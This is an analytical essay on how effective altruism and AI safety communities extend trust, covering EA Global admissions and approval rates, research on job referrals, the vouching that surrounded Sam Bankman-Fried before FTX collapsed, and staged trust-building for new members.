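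CEA rejected Li in the winter of 2021, when she had assumed the application was a formality and put little effort into it. She applied again in April 2022 and heard nothing for four months. Amy Labenz of CEA's events team saw her complaint and spent over an hour on a video call with her. Li then began going to EA events in New York, where she felt welcome. CEA rejected her again a week after the call.

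Li spent two hours on her third application. She described her medical practice, which brought in $60,000 a month after nine months, and said she paid herself nothing and planned to fund work on animal welfare. She also mentioned prominent people who had known her work, including Sam Bankman-Fried, who was still well regarded two months before FTX collapsed. CEA rejected her again and declined to give feedback.

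Li spent many hours guessing why CEA had rejected her. She wondered whether it no longer cared about animals, thought she would compete with other organisations for staff, or disliked her remark that she might meet a partner at the conference. Labenz replied on the Forum that she had explained the initial rejection during the call and recommended an EAGx, and that she did not think Li's post reflected what she had said. She would not say more because CEA does not discuss applications in public. Li accepted that Labenz had given her a specific reason, but did not trust that it was the only one, or a good one.

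Outsiders can't tell from this whether CEA was wrong. Li took its decision about who should attend one weekend as a judgement on twelve years of effort. But she stayed involved, speaking at an animal-advocacy conference that year and organising a meeting there for almost 30 EA members.

Other people may be less resilient. CEA twice rejected one commenter on Alexander's post and both times admitted their partner, a beginner who wanted to go for fun. The commenter changed their life plans as a result. Labenz thought this might have happened while CEA was experimenting with a preference for people who were not yet highly engaged, so the commenter may have been rejected for being more committed.

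Li proposed sending rejected applicants a standard reason and a suggested next step, surveying them afterwards, publishing the approval rates and letting outsiders check a random sample of decisions. CEA published the rates about two years later.

### The bar CEA published

In late 2024 CEA explained how it decides on applications and gave examples of each outcome. One member of staff reads each application, and one or two others read borderline ones. They may look the applicant up online and sometimes contact referees. They mainly consider two things. One is "EA context", meaning how well the applicant understands and has engaged with EA's core ideas. The other is whether the applicant wants, and is now in a position, to advance in a career that fits EA's principles or help others do so.

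| What the applicant says | Likely decision | CEA's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Is finishing a doctorate in molecular biology, leans towards alternative proteins and is also looking into biosecurity | Accept | Uncertainty is fine if the reasoning is clear |
| Works on a cause EA usually ignores, and explains why EA is mistaken | Accept | Disagrees thoughtfully rather than misunderstanding |
| Is new to EA but has over 15 years' experience of running non-profits | Sometimes accept | Has skills EA lacks |
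| Plans to start an AI safety organisation, with no details or relevant experience | Reject | Nobody can tell how the plan would work |
| Mainly wants to meet like-minded people to discuss EA with | Reject | Doesn't intend to act on EA's principles as a result |
| Will improve the world by volunteering at an animal shelter, with no explanation | Reject | Shows no sign of knowing EA's core ideas |

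These criteria test applicants' knowledge and plans, but they are weak evidence of motives. An ambitious student who only wants contacts could write something like the biologist's answer after one introductory course. A lonely member who admits he wants company will probably fail, even though he told the truth. This may be the right result for a professional conference, since the student may do useful work and the member could find company at a local group.

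The criteria can also exclude clearly committed people. CEA has acknowledged that people who donate while working in all kinds of jobs were historically the lifeblood of EA, but says EA Global is mostly for people making other kinds of decisions. Since 2024 it has also given less weight to EA context for applicants with long professional experience, because it wants more of them to attend.

CEA keeps some admissions details private because it fears that applicants would write whatever would get them in. Critics replied that CEA's staff don't have to follow a formula, so they could still reject someone who had merely learned the right phrases. They also pointed out that secrecy makes it hard for members to judge whether CEA chooses well. CEA's concern is more convincing for the wording of answers than for feedback such as "you didn't explain your plan", since an applicant can respond to that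 only by explaining one. CEA says it often gives such feedback when it has any, but that with thousands of applications it often has nothing constructive to say.

### Approval rates since 2019

The published rates surprised many members. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Year | Applicants | Approved | Rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,414 | 67.7% | 457 |
| 2021 | 1,768 | 91.9% | 143 |
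| 2022 | 5,988 | 76.0% | 1,440 |
| 2023 | 4,036 | 76.2% | 962 |
| 2024 | 3,460 | 84.5% | 538 |

The 2021 rate is unusually high because CEA also invited people to attend online that year. One member had assumed from discussions on the Forum that the usual rate was much lower. Another called the news "a real spit in the face" to people who had failed to get in.

Applications to EA Global fell in both 2023 and 2024. CEA gave several possible reasons, including less money for travel. It also suspected that many people who clearly met the standard weren't applying because they thought the standard was high. Some apparently feared they weren't worth the cost of their place. Alexander had made a similar argument two years earlier. EA Global's selective reputation may have put off more people than its staff rejected, and probably put off modest people more than confident ones.

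Newcomers are less likely than average to be admitted. CEA's university groups staff reported, in *Uni Groups Team's quick takes*, that about three-quarters of undergraduates got into EA Global in 2024, but only about half of first-time undergraduate applicants got into the Bay Area conference in 2025. One of the staff, a former group organiser, had been "wildly miscalibrated" about the acceptance rate. They also warned that telling many people the rate is high might attract applicants who know nothing about EA, which would lower the rate.

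CEA has not published an overall rate for 2025 or 2026 alongside these figures. Its announcement of the 2026 conferences, by IvanB, referred applicants to the late-2024 figures. It also said that one approval now covers all three conferences in a year, and that anyone CEA rejects can apply again once applications for the next conference have closed. Solar (2026), in *David Solar's quick takes*, said that London had already received more applications than the year before and that the standard was more accessible than people often assume.

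Lack of money also keeps people away. By a CEA staff member's count, 216 people cancelled their 2024 tickets because they couldn't afford to attend. In another count, 360 people didn't come to the Bay Area or London after CEA refused them travel support. The two groups may overlap, and some of the 360 may have had other reasons, but together they could be as large as the 538 rejections.

### What the bar costs and what it saves

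Alexander estimated how many people EA might lose by rejecting conference applicants, though he called the estimate "totally made up". If CEA rejected 1,000 people a year, 5% might become angry or discouraged and leave EA. Another 5% might leave for unrelated reasons but would have stayed if they had gone to the conference and enjoyed it. EA would then lose 100 people a year.

Applying his 10% to the real numbers gives a loss of about 54 people in 2024 and 144 in 2022. These figures may be slightly too high even if the 10% is right, because someone CEA rejected repeatedly, like Constance Li, may count more than once. Nathan said that CEA had studied the question and found a real but relatively small effect, with rejected applicants somewhat less likely to apply again or engage with EA. He was more concerned about people who never apply. Li objected that applying again is a poor measure of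 morale, since the form fills in old answers and people can reapply even as they lose heart. Discouragement also doesn't account for Alexander's second group, who would have left anyway unless the conference had changed their minds.

The bar's effect on attendance can be roughly estimated. CEA approved about 2,920 people in 2024, and 2,294 attended, according to Li and colleagues. If it had also accepted all 538, and they had been equally likely to come, about 420 more people would have attended. They would have made up just over 15% of the larger crowd.

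*A reflection on EA Global London*, by the conference's programme lead, suggests that the 1,596 people at the June 2025 event probably had over 10,000 meetings, or 12 to 13 per person. At that rate, if attendees chose whom to meet at random, each of the original 2,294 would have had about two meetings with people CEA had meant to keep out. If these meetings lasted half an hour each and were a complete waste, the original attendees would have lost about 2,300 hours in total. The extra places would have cost about $670,000 at the 2024 average of $1,600 per person, though an extra attendee usually costs less than the average.

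| Share of rejected people lost to EA | Members kept by accepting all 538 | Hours wasted per member kept | Cost per member kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (Alexander's guess) | 54 | 43 | $12,500 |
| 3% | 16 | 140 | $42,000 |
| 1% | 5 | 430 | $125,000 |

If Alexander's guess is right, the bar is a bad tradeoff, because keeping someone who might spend decades working on pandemics or AI is well worth 43 hours of dull conversation and $12,500. At 1%, the time and money are large enough to make the tradeoff debatable. Applying also takes time. The form has three short questions, but one applicant reported spending three hours or more on it. If the average is 40 minutes, the 3,460 applicants spent about 2,300 hours applying, as long as the wasted meetings would have taken.

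So the bar is worthwhile only if wrongful admissions would do more harm than wasting the time of the people who meet them. CEA believes they would. Its main concern is that an open conference would attract many more unsuitable people than apply now. If 1,260 such people came instead of 420, the hours wasted per member kept would roughly double, to about 95 at Alexander's rate and 950 at the 1% rate.

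CEA also fears that senior people would lose interest. If 50 of them stayed away, each would have to keep or bring in about one committed member a year just by attending to make up for the 54 members lost at Alexander's rate, which seems a lot to expect. At the 1% rate, every ten senior people would together have to keep or bring in about one, which is easy to believe. Nobody has published a reliable figure for either loss. CEA could survey people a year after rejecting them, and privately ask its regular senior attendees whether they would still come.

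The conference's recent growth suggests that senior people don't mind a larger crowd in itself. Attendance rose by 28% in 2025, to 2,943, while the admission bar stayed the same. Li and colleagues credit the growth mainly to more emails and to moving the American East Coast event to New York. Average satisfaction rose at all three conferences. In London, 523 people rated how likely they were to recommend the event at 9.07 out of 10 on average, the highest score so far, and the net cost fell to about $850 per person.

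In a survey at a 2022 San Francisco conference, 53% of respondents wanted the number of attendees to stay the same, 34% wanted more and 14% wanted fewer. But the survey covered only people who had been admitted and chose to come. One member skipped a London conference because they found that its growth had made conversations shorter and the people worth meeting harder to find. The survey also can't show what would happen if the average attendee knew less about EA.

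### Easier events beside selective ones

If CEA set a single bar for senior professionals, most students would have nowhere to go, but if it set the bar for students, the professionals might stop coming. CEA runs several kinds of event instead. *What are EA Global and EAGx Events?* explains that CEA chooses the speakers and attendees for EA Global, while community members organise EAGx events with its support. Across 2024 and 2025, EAGx events accepted about 82% of undergraduates who applied and 76% of those applying for the first time, according to Uni Groups Team.

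CEA has recently expanded its other events for people at an early stage. It ran nine EA Summits in 2025, up from three, and attendance rose from 409 to 1,095 without raising the cost per attendance. Attendance at its virtual events rose from 1,230 to 2,630, helped by EA Connect, its largest event ever. A student rejected from EA Global can therefore find another event much more easily than in 2022, when Nathan confirmed that CEA had no open conference.

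Easier events don't prevent all the disappointment of rejection, since about one in four undergraduates applying to an EAGx for the first time is still rejected. EAGx events are also mainly for people from the surrounding region, and the CEA employee who ran them in 2022 wanted about one per region each year. A critic thought this would harm the network by separating a well-connected core from everyone else. Another member said that people treat going to EA Global, rather than an EAGx, as the sign of who belongs to EA, and was uncomfortable that CEA had so much control over this. Some suggested a plainer name, such as "EA Professionals Networking Event", because "EA Global" sounds open to the whole movement.

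A marketing professional proposed copying South by Southwest, the technology festival in Austin, Texas. Anyone can buy a day pass, while important people meet at private gatherings that most visitors never hear about. The marketer never felt rejected because they didn't know the gatherings were happening. This approach would spare people's feelings, but organisers can only invite people they have heard of. An application form gives an unknown engineer in a small town a better chance, even if it sometimes leads to rejection.

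### Admission by default

After CEA disclosed that it approved 84% of applicants, some members asked why it didn't accept everyone except those who were clearly a bad fit. One of them doubted that many unsuitable people were waiting to get in. CEA replied that removing the bar would also remove the burden of applying, so far more unsuitable people might apply, perhaps without many of the people the bar had deterred. It repeated that if attendees were a worse fit on average, chance conversations would suffer, and senior people might then gradually lose interest.

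CEA could test this without risking its main event by opening one EAGx to everyone in its region. It could charge a modest fee to discourage people with only a passing interest, and offer free places to people who can't afford it. It could then compare attendees' ratings and later careers with those from a similar EAGx with the usual bar. EA Global was closer to open in 2016 and, according to Labenz, had various drawbacks that year. But CEA's own review called the conference a success, and the complaints it singled out were about persistent marketing emails, late decisions and last-minute changes to the programme, rather than about who was there.

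Shorter forms would achieve some of this. Members have suggested accepting some people on a brief early application and asking the rest for more, or letting group organisers hand out referral codes. CEA replied that it had little staff time for extra steps and was wary of complicating the process, although deciding the clearest cases quickly might save time overall.

Screening for misconduct is the strongest reason to keep some control over entry. An organiser who knows that someone has harassed people at past events should not admit him, however well he understands EA. To do this, organisers need records of complaints and a way to check names against them, but they don't need every applicant to write an essay about career plans. Warning signs in people with no record are harder to judge. In 2022 CEA's staff said that in many cases where people were upset about a rejection, there were clear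 reasons for it in their background or behaviour that CEA could not share. Outsiders can't check this, and it can make people suspect anyone CEA rejects, including those who just wrote too little in their application. Organisers should therefore separate decisions about misconduct from decisions about fit, and should at least tell rejected applicants which kind of decision it was and let them appeal.

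### Where strict selection makes sense

Unlike a conference place, a place on an AI safety research programme uses up a mentor's time as well as money. About 2,200 people competed for about 120 MATS offers in summer 2026. Alexander's 10% would imply a loss of about 208 of them, far more than at EA Global, but MATS could not avoid this by accepting everyone, because a mentor who now supervises three fellows would then have about 55. The programme has to be strict, and should focus on choosing well, finding more mentors, and telling rejected applicants about programmes that are easier to get into, such as SPAR or BlueDot Impact's courses.

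Selection should also be strict where access itself is dangerous. Suppose a laboratory wants help testing whether an unreleased model can carry out cyberattacks. If one of 100 applicants would misuse what he learned, it would be reasonable to reject several honest applicants to keep him out, as long as they can work on something less sensitive. They can still attend an EAGx, take a course or publish research using public models, none of which gives them the dangerous access.

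The laboratory should also make its own checks, because less selective events and programs admit people for different purposes. An applicant's EA Global badge shows only that CEA expected them to benefit from a weekend of conversations, based on three short answers usually read by one person.

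## How far can referrals and personal vouching be relied on?

A referral can add private knowledge of how someone behaves over time, and it can put the referrer's reputation behind that knowledge. A laboratory deciding whom to give access to a dangerous model will learn more from someone who has worked with the applicant than from the conferences he has attended. His former manager may know that he once reported a mistake nobody else would have found, or that he borrowed a colleague's password to save ten minutes, and neither would be on his CV. She also risks losing the laboratory's trust if he turns out badly.

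A referral sometimes adds neither much information about the person nor much risk to the referrer's reputation. A mentor who supervised a fellow for ten weeks may have seen little of him except his research. A referrer's reputation is at risk only if somebody notices the mistake and remembers who made the recommendation. If a funder can't tell whether a year of research was wasted or just unlucky, it also can't tell whether the referrer was careless. Referrers therefore risk least when the work is hard to evaluate, which is also when the person's motives matter most.

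### Where the two communities use referrals

Much vouching happens in conversation and leaves no record. Some is more formal, such as BlueDot's introductions to employers, references from MATS mentors, and the calls CEA staff sometimes make to an EA Global applicant's referees.

Group organisers have suggested two kinds of referral code for EA conferences. With the first, an organiser would give codes to particular members to show that she recommends them. With the second, people would earn a reward for inviting others to apply, whether or not they knew much about them. Only the first is vouching, because CEA would soon ignore an organiser's codes if she gave them to everyone.

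Hiring managers and recruiters in AI safety have also asked for a shared database of candidates, which one recruiter described as good practice in another field. Kairos's Talent Commons would be such a database. A mentor could write one careful assessment instead of ten hurried ones. But if a fellowship admits someone because of that assessment, an employer who sees both the assessment and the fellowship may count two favourable judgements when there has been only one.

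### Do referred people make better workers?

The broadest evidence comes from ordinary companies. *The Value of Hiring through Employee Referrals* (Burks, Cowgill and colleagues, 2015) used personnel records from nine large firms in call centres, trucking and high technology. Referred applicants were more likely to get an offer and to accept it, although their measured skills were similar to other applicants'. Once hired, they were about as productive as other workers on most measures, but they were less likely to leave. Referred truck drivers also had fewer accidents, and referred workers in high technology produced more patents.

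These advantages are modest and suggest that a referral helps most with things an application doesn't show, such as whether a driver is careful. The study compared people whom firms had hired in the usual way, so it can't show that the referral caused the difference, since careful drivers may have more friends willing to recommend them.

Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem with an experiment that introduced referral programmes at random in the stores of a grocery chain. Larger bonuses brought in more referrals, but of lower quality. Having a programme reduced the rate at which workers left by 15%, even though it produced only modestly more referrals. Referred workers stayed longer, but most of the effect came from other workers staying longer in stores that had a programme. The best-supported explanation is that staff liked having a say in hiring. *What Do Employee Referral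 Programs Do?* (Friebel, Heinz and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the study, found signs that people made referrals both for the money and to help their friends.

The result counts against paying people to invite applicants to EA conferences, at least if the payment is large. It also means an organisation can't judge its referrals by whether its staff are happy and stay, since they may be staying because someone asked for their opinion.

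### What referrers know, and when they use it

In *Who Gets the Job Referral?*, Beaman and Magruder (2012) tested whether people know which of their friends would do a job well, and whether they act on that knowledge. In 2009 they went door to door on the edge of Kolkata and invited men to a short paid session. The 561 men in the main part of the experiment solved timed puzzles with coloured squares and received 135 rupees, more than the typical daily income there.

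Beaman and Magruder then offered each man money to come back with a male friend or relative who would be good at the puzzles. Some men drew a fixed fee of 60, 80 or 110 rupees. Others drew 60 rupees plus a bonus of up to 20 or up to 50 rupees, depending on the friend's score. When the friends arrived, the researchers announced that they would pay the full bonus whatever the score, so the bonus could influence whom a man chose but gave him no reason to pay his friend to try harder.

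About 72% of the men brought someone. Among those offered a fixed fee, about 15% brought a relative and 13% a coworker. The 50-rupee bonus raised the share who brought coworkers by about 8 percentage points and reduced the share who brought relatives by about 7, though the estimate for relatives is imprecise. The 20-rupee bonus made no clear difference to either share.

Only the men who had done well on the puzzles brought better solvers when the large bonus was at stake. Beaman and Magruder also asked the men to predict their friends' scores. The more able men's predictions were informative, while the less able men's were almost useless. The able men's choices were still better after the researchers adjusted for the friends' age, schooling, occupation and scores on two reasoning tests, so these men knew something that an employer with a CV and a short test would have missed.

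A referrer therefore needs both the ability to judge and a reason to be candid. An EA group organiser who recommends a friend for a grant usually has no bonus at stake, and may badly want to help the friend. She may also be a poor judge of the work. If she has never run a research project, she can say whether her friend is kind and punctual, but probably not whether his plan for studying deceptive AI makes sense.

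The Kolkata job lasted an afternoon and the men had no continuing relationship with the employer, so they were not protecting a reputation. A researcher who expects to recommend people for the next twenty years has more reason to be careful, but also more reason to please her friends, who will be recommending people too. The experiment measured skill at puzzles. Nobody has run a similar one on honesty, which friends may find harder to judge because dishonest people have reason to hide their dishonesty from them.

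### Whom referrers leave out

*Do Job Networks Disadvantage Women?* (Beaman, Keleher and Magruder, 2018) reports on a real recruitment drive in Malawi. In 2011 the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action was hiring survey staff there and particularly wanted more women. It put up fliers in two cities, and 816 people came to be tested, 38% of them women. The researchers then invited each applicant to refer someone else, randomly assigning them to refer a man, a woman, or anyone they liked. They also varied the payment for referring, which for some applicants depended on whether the person they referred met the standard.

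When applicants could refer anyone they chose, only 30% of the people they referred were women. Men referred men 77% of the time, while women referred women 43% of the time. Women made up 35% of the people who met the standard after answering the fliers, and 28% of those who met it after being referred.

The men did know suitable women. Men told to refer a woman brought someone just as often as men told to refer a man (84%), and the women they brought met the standard about as often. Men who could choose freely referred women 21% of the time on performance pay and 23% on fixed fees. Performance pay led men to refer better men, but not better women.

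If the organisation had hired only through referrals, and each group had referred the next at these rates, the share of women would have fallen from 38% to 31% in the first round and then settled at about 29%. A manager who joined after the first round would have seen a nearly steady share and might not have suspected a problem.

These referrals came from applicants rather than employees, and some applicants may have avoided naming a strong rival. Other research suggests that women also gain less than men from job networks in richer countries. EA's figures are less clear, since women in EA are more likely than men to have first heard of it from someone they knew. But telling a friend about an idea is different from recommending her for a grant, and nobody has published the share of women among the people EA members refer.

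The same thing can happen to anyone outside the usual circle. A grantmaker in London who asks colleagues for names will hear about people in London, but not about the engineer from a town with no group, even if one of those colleagues once took a course with him. But the Malawi experiment also suggests that people who are asked for a particular kind of candidate can often find one, so the grantmaker could ask each colleague for a strong candidate who has never worked in London.

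### Who vouched for Sam Bankman-Fried

Most failed referrals cost an employer a few months' salary. EA's costliest failure of trust involved Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange, FTX, was missing more than $8 billion of its customers' money when it collapsed. William MacAskill met Bankman-Fried in 2013, when he was an undergraduate at MIT, and persuaded him to try earning to give, so Bankman-Fried was not an outsider who had learned the right vocabulary to get a grant.

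The fullest public account is TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* (March 2023), which draws on documents from the time and interviews with seven people. It begins with Alameda Research, the trading firm that Bankman-Fried started in 2017 with Tara Mac Aulay, a former chief executive of CEA. They planned to donate half of its profits, and almost all the early staff came from EA. Membership of the community already worked as a kind of reference when the firm raised its first capital, which came from two EA donors. Luke Ding, a former currency trader, invested $6 million, and Jaan Tallinn lent cryptocurrency worth $110 million. People who were there told TIME that without EA donors the firm would have needed months to raise close to that sum, and would never have got such good terms.

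By 2022 MacAskill was endorsing Bankman-Fried publicly, saying on 80,000 Hours' podcast that he was "remarkably aligned" with him. Nick Beckstead, another philosopher prominent in EA, ran the FTX Future Fund, which gave away over $160 million in under nine months. When Elon Musk was buying Twitter, MacAskill offered to introduce him to Bankman-Fried as a possible partner. Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for Bankman-Fried. MacAskill replied "Very much so!" and added that Bankman-Fried was very dedicated to making humanity's long-term future go well.

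That answer was about mission alignment, and it may have been true, but Musk presumably wanted to know whether he could do business with the man being vouched for. Someone who wants to save the world can still lie to his investors, and if he believes that billions of lives depend on his success, he may also find it easier to excuse a lie. A referrer who knows a person's aims well can easily mistake that knowledge for evidence of honesty.

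### The warnings of 2018

Within months of Alameda's founding, Bankman-Fried's colleagues had begun to distrust him. Naia Bouscal, one of its engineers, said the firm had no clear record of its trades and didn't know how much money it had. Two people said Bankman-Fried had registered himself as the sole owner after agreeing to hold 40%.

In April 2018 four managers at Alameda Research called Sam Bankman-Fried to a meeting, offered to buy him out and threatened to leave if he stayed. In their planning document, they accused him of misreporting numbers and failing to tell investors about poor results, and wrote, "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain." He refused to resign, and the four managers left, along with roughly half of the 30 employees.

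Before and after that meeting, Mac Aulay and others warned MacAskill, Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, about Bankman-Fried, according to four people who knew of the conversations. At least three people warned MacAskill personally. They said Bankman-Fried was dishonest, had relationships with subordinates and refused ordinary business controls. TIME's sources said the leaders played down the complaints as a normal start-up quarrel or one person's word against another's. In an email, one senior member of EA wrote that MacAskill had dismissed such worries as "rumor".

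The warnings had some effect. By the end of 2018 senior people were discussing whether Bankman-Fried should remain on CEA's board, and he left it in 2019. One person said CEA had also held an internal investigation that year, partly conducted by MacAskill. CEA did not answer TIME's questions about why he left. If he left because of the warnings, the people who received grants from him three years later had no way of knowing.

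TIME's account is one-sided in places, partly because MacAskill and Beckstead declined to give their side while lawyers were investigating, and Karnofsky didn't respond. Many of its sources were anonymous, some had lost a fight with Bankman-Fried, and Bouscal is a close friend of Mac Aulay's. The planning document and the emails are stronger evidence because they date from years before FTX collapsed. Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* (2022) also reported the early doubts within days of the collapse.

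### What people could have known

The people who complained about Bankman-Fried in 2018 did not foresee the fraud or allege a particular crime. He founded FTX in the spring of 2019, and prosecutors date the fraud from that year, so FTX had no customers when his managers confronted him.

| Fact | Who could have known it |
|---|---|
| Four managers and about half the staff left Alameda after accusing him of dishonesty | Leaders of EA, in 2018 |
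| He resisted ordinary accounting and business controls | Alameda's staff, and the leaders they told, in 2018 |
| He left CEA's board | Anyone who checked, in 2019, but without the reason |
| He was spending FTX customers' money | He and a few close associates until late 2022 |

A rough calculation with invented figures gives an idea of how informative the first two facts were. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 founders go on to commit a large fraud, and that half of those ten lose much of their staff early on over accusations of lying, as do 2% of the honest founders. Five fraudsters and about 20 honest founders would then have such a history, so the warning would raise the chance of fraud from 1% to about 20%.

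If the chance of fraud was 20%, fraud was still unlikely, and it would have been wrong to accuse Bankman-Fried of it. But 20% is far too high to vouch for him with "Very much so!" The mistake was to look for the strong proof needed to judge him guilty, when doubts alone are enough reason to decline to recommend someone. MacAskill could have told Musk that he admired Bankman-Fried's aims, that several former colleagues had questioned his honesty, and that Musk should talk to them.

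EA leaders could easily have checked the complaints in 2018. Some distrusted Mac Aulay because of disputes during her time at CEA, and it is reasonable to doubt a single witness who has enemies. But about 15 people had left Alameda, so a leader who thought it was one person's word against another's could have called five of the others.

In December 2022 Effective Ventures, then CEA's parent charity, commissioned lawyers to carry out an independent investigation. In 2024, after a jury had convicted Bankman-Fried, it reported that the investigation had found no evidence that anyone at the charity knew of the fraud. That finding doesn't settle whether those who heard the warnings responded sensibly, because they could have stopped recommending him without knowing of a crime.

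### One bad actor, or a fault in how people gave trust?

After FTX collapsed, MacAskill said Bankman-Fried had deceived and betrayed him, along with customers, employees and investors. Much supports this view. Professional investors with more at stake and better access to the accounts also believed Bankman-Fried. Journalists who look back from a disaster will nearly always find warnings. EA's leaders may have heard similar complaints about other founders who turned out to be honest, but nobody has counted such cases.

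Besceli argues that FTX happened "within EA" as well as to it, because many of the movement's leaders supported and celebrated Bankman-Fried. People in EA often defer to leaders and experts. He thinks this is sensible, since nobody can work out everything alone, but safe only if the leaders deserve it, so he would put governance, transparency and accountability ahead of repairing the brand. He credits Effective Ventures with publishing useful lessons from FTX, but thinks CEA's strategy treats such work as secondary.

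Bankman-Fried is responsible for the fraud, and it might have gone undetected however careful philosophers had been. But in 2018 other people decided how to treat the complaints about him, who should hear of them, and what to tell strangers about him afterwards. Besceli has the better case on those decisions, because the same habits would protect the next untrustworthy donor. They would also do harm without a fraud, since the people who had worked for Bankman-Fried had real grievances whether or not he later stole anything.

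One mistake is to treat endorsements as independent when they aren't. Someone who looked up Sam Bankman-Fried in 2022 would have found Will MacAskill's praise, Nick Beckstead's job at the FTX Foundation, large grants to respected organisations and a record of early backing from EA donors. These looked like separate judgements. How far each relied on the others isn't public, but the people involved knew one another and some had heard the same story.

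Suppose an honest person is twice as likely as a dishonest one to win any single endorsement, and that one candidate in ten is dishonest. Five independent endorsements cut the chance that a candidate is dishonest to about 0.3%. If four of the five people only copied the first, the chance is still about 5%, though the list of endorsers looks the same.

Conflicts of interest were another problem. The Future Fund gave about $33 million to organisations connected to MacAskill, including $13.9 million to CEA and $17.9 million to Longview Philanthropy, which he advised. Even if he wanted none of it for himself, he believed the money would help protect humanity's future, which made it harder to ask questions that might stop the funding. A former colleague told TIME that nobody would have given Bankman-Fried another chance if he hadn't been so rich.

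People also had reasons to keep quiet. One early Alameda employee who saw the behaviour and said nothing told TIME that Bankman-Fried's standing in EA, strengthened by his friendship with MacAskill, discouraged anyone who hoped to work in the movement from speaking up. Another, who did speak up, recalled him making it clear that MacAskill and Karnofsky would believe him over any critic. Vouching is supposed to expose the referrer to some risk, but here Bankman-Fried's friendship with respected people put the risk on his critics. A leader who has praised someone for years also has to admit a mistake to withdraw the praise, so concern for his own reputation can make him slower to change his mind.

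Lastly, people praised in public but kept their doubts private. If six of the ten people who know a donor admire him and four distrust him, but only the admirers speak openly, an outsider sees six endorsements and no objections. A student who applied to the Future Fund in 2022 was in that position, as was an FTX customer who had heard that its founder was giving his fortune away.

Some members still prefer to deal with bad actors privately. In an EA Forum discussion, one commenter argued that networks of trust normally handle them, that vague public warnings damage a community, and that little goes wrong as long as such people stay out of senior roles. The commenter then offered to discuss specific cases in private. Public accusations without evidence do hurt innocent people, but Bankman-Fried had held one of the most senior roles in EA, and the warnings about him went no further than the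 network of trust.

### Rules that would help

The easiest rule is to ask referrers how they know what they say about an applicant. "She's excellent" might come from two years of sharing an office or from something a friend said at a conference. A funder could ask when the referrer last worked with the applicant, what the referrer saw the applicant do, and whose opinion the referrer is repeating. The funder can then count endorsements that repeat the same person's opinion as one. The funder should also ask what the referrer is vouching for, since someone may be a reliable witness to an applicant's research and have no idea how the applicant handles money.

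Referrers should disclose anything that they, or a cause they support, stand to gain. A recommendation can still be useful if the candidate funds the referrer's institute, but a stranger can't take the funding into account without knowing about it. When a candidate is also a donor, the funder or employer needs at least one opinion from someone who has never received the candidate's money.

For important roles, a gatekeeper should also speak to people the applicant didn't suggest, particularly former subordinates and colleagues who left, because almost anyone can find three referees who like him. This takes time and can alert the applicant's current employer that he is looking for a job, so the gatekeeper should ask his permission and do it only for finalists.

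Organisations should record who vouched for whom, when, and on what basis. There will usually be too few recommendations per referrer to tell which referrers are reliable. Suppose 20 people each recommend ten candidates, and every candidate has a 5% chance of turning out badly, whoever recommended them. By chance alone, one or two of the 20 will probably have recommended at least two bad candidates, and a funder who stopped trusting them would be punishing bad luck. The record is more useful when a grantee turns out to have lied, because the funder can find the other grants that relied on the same referrer's word, or on the grantee's, and review them. It also lets a referrer withdraw a recommendation she no longer stands by.

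People need a way to raise concerns that doesn't go through the accused person's friends or beneficiaries. In EA, CEA's community health team takes complaints, but anyone who commissions an inquiry should first check that the investigator has no close tie to the person concerned. Critics should be able to speak in confidence, but the accused should learn enough to answer, or a rival could end someone's career with a private accusation. The distrust of Mac Aulay shows that private opinion can also be unfair to the person raising the alarm.

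If several people have made similar complaints about someone, the investigator should disclose them to each organisation about to rely on that person, and say whether anyone has checked them. A shared database such as Talent Commons could do this, as long as each entry includes a named source and a date, and candidates can reply. An entry with only the words "concerns about judgement" would stay on a candidate's record for years without giving them anything specific to answer.

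Gatekeepers should also let people apply without a referral, and give those applicants a real chance. If a fund fills eight of its ten places before it reads the public applications, those applicants are competing for only two places. The fund could reserve a share of places for people without a referral, and have reviewers score every proposal before they see who recommended the applicant. If it then followed both groups for two or three years, it would learn whether referrals select better applicants than the open process does, which neither community seems to know.

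How much checking is worthwhile depends on what the person will control. Nobody needs a reference to join a reading group. For a $50,000 grant, one call to someone who has worked with the applicant may be enough. Someone who will control millions needs separate accounts, a board that can dismiss him, and an auditor, however many people vouch for him. Alameda's managers had tried to introduce some basic controls. The donors who supplied its first $116 million could have made those controls a condition of the money.

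## How should trust and support develop after someone joins?

Most people who come to control money or confidential information in these communities start with much smaller jobs, such as putting out chairs before a talk. Organisations can use how well someone does those jobs to decide what to trust them with next. They also need to keep checking people who have already earned some trust, and to treat newcomers well enough that the good ones stay.

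### Trusting people in stages

In *Trust as a bottleneck to growing teams quickly* (2024), adapted from a document he wrote for Anthropic, Ben Kuhn argues that it is often reasonable not to trust a colleague yet. He did not fully trust two of his managers to plan their teams' work a week after they joined, when they had barely set up their laptops. Two months later both were doing well. His trust also depends on the task. He doesn't assume that a manager can deal with an employee who is doing badly until he has seen them do it.

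Low trust takes up a lot of time. The person in charge has to go through the details, and the other person has to make the work easy to inspect. Kuhn once saw engineers with a tight deadline build something they thought unnecessary, because getting permission to drop it would have taken longer. By contrast, about 25 people at Anthropic could split up an urgent search for a software bug because they trusted each other to do their parts. A team that grows from 25 people to 50 in a year goes from 300 pairs of people to 1,225, and hundreds of those pairs will never have worked together.

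One of Kuhn's suggestions for building trust is to give someone a trial task and watch it more closely than usual. He is writing mostly about competence, and the method needs some changes to test motives, because people usually behave well when they know someone is watching. The following invented example shows how a local group and a small fund might do it.

| Role | What she may do | What someone else checks |
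|---|---|---|
| Event volunteer | Spend up to £100 on food for a talk | An organiser compares the receipts with the claim and asks the other volunteers what she was like to work with |
| Treasurer | Prepare payments from a £20,000 budget, but not release them | A second person approves each payment, and a third compares the accounts with the bank statement every month |
| Grant adviser | Recommend grants of up to £10,000, but not approve them | She first assesses 20 old applications without seeing the decisions. For six months, another adviser then rereads her recommendations and some of her rejections |

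As a volunteer, she can waste an evening and £100. Suppose she forgets to confirm the caterer's booking, the caterer cancels, and she tells the organisers at once. Kuhn thinks owning up like this matters a great deal, because people can safely try you on harder work if you will ask for help when you need it. The organisers now have a reason to make her treasurer, but they have learned little about how she handles money when nobody is checking.

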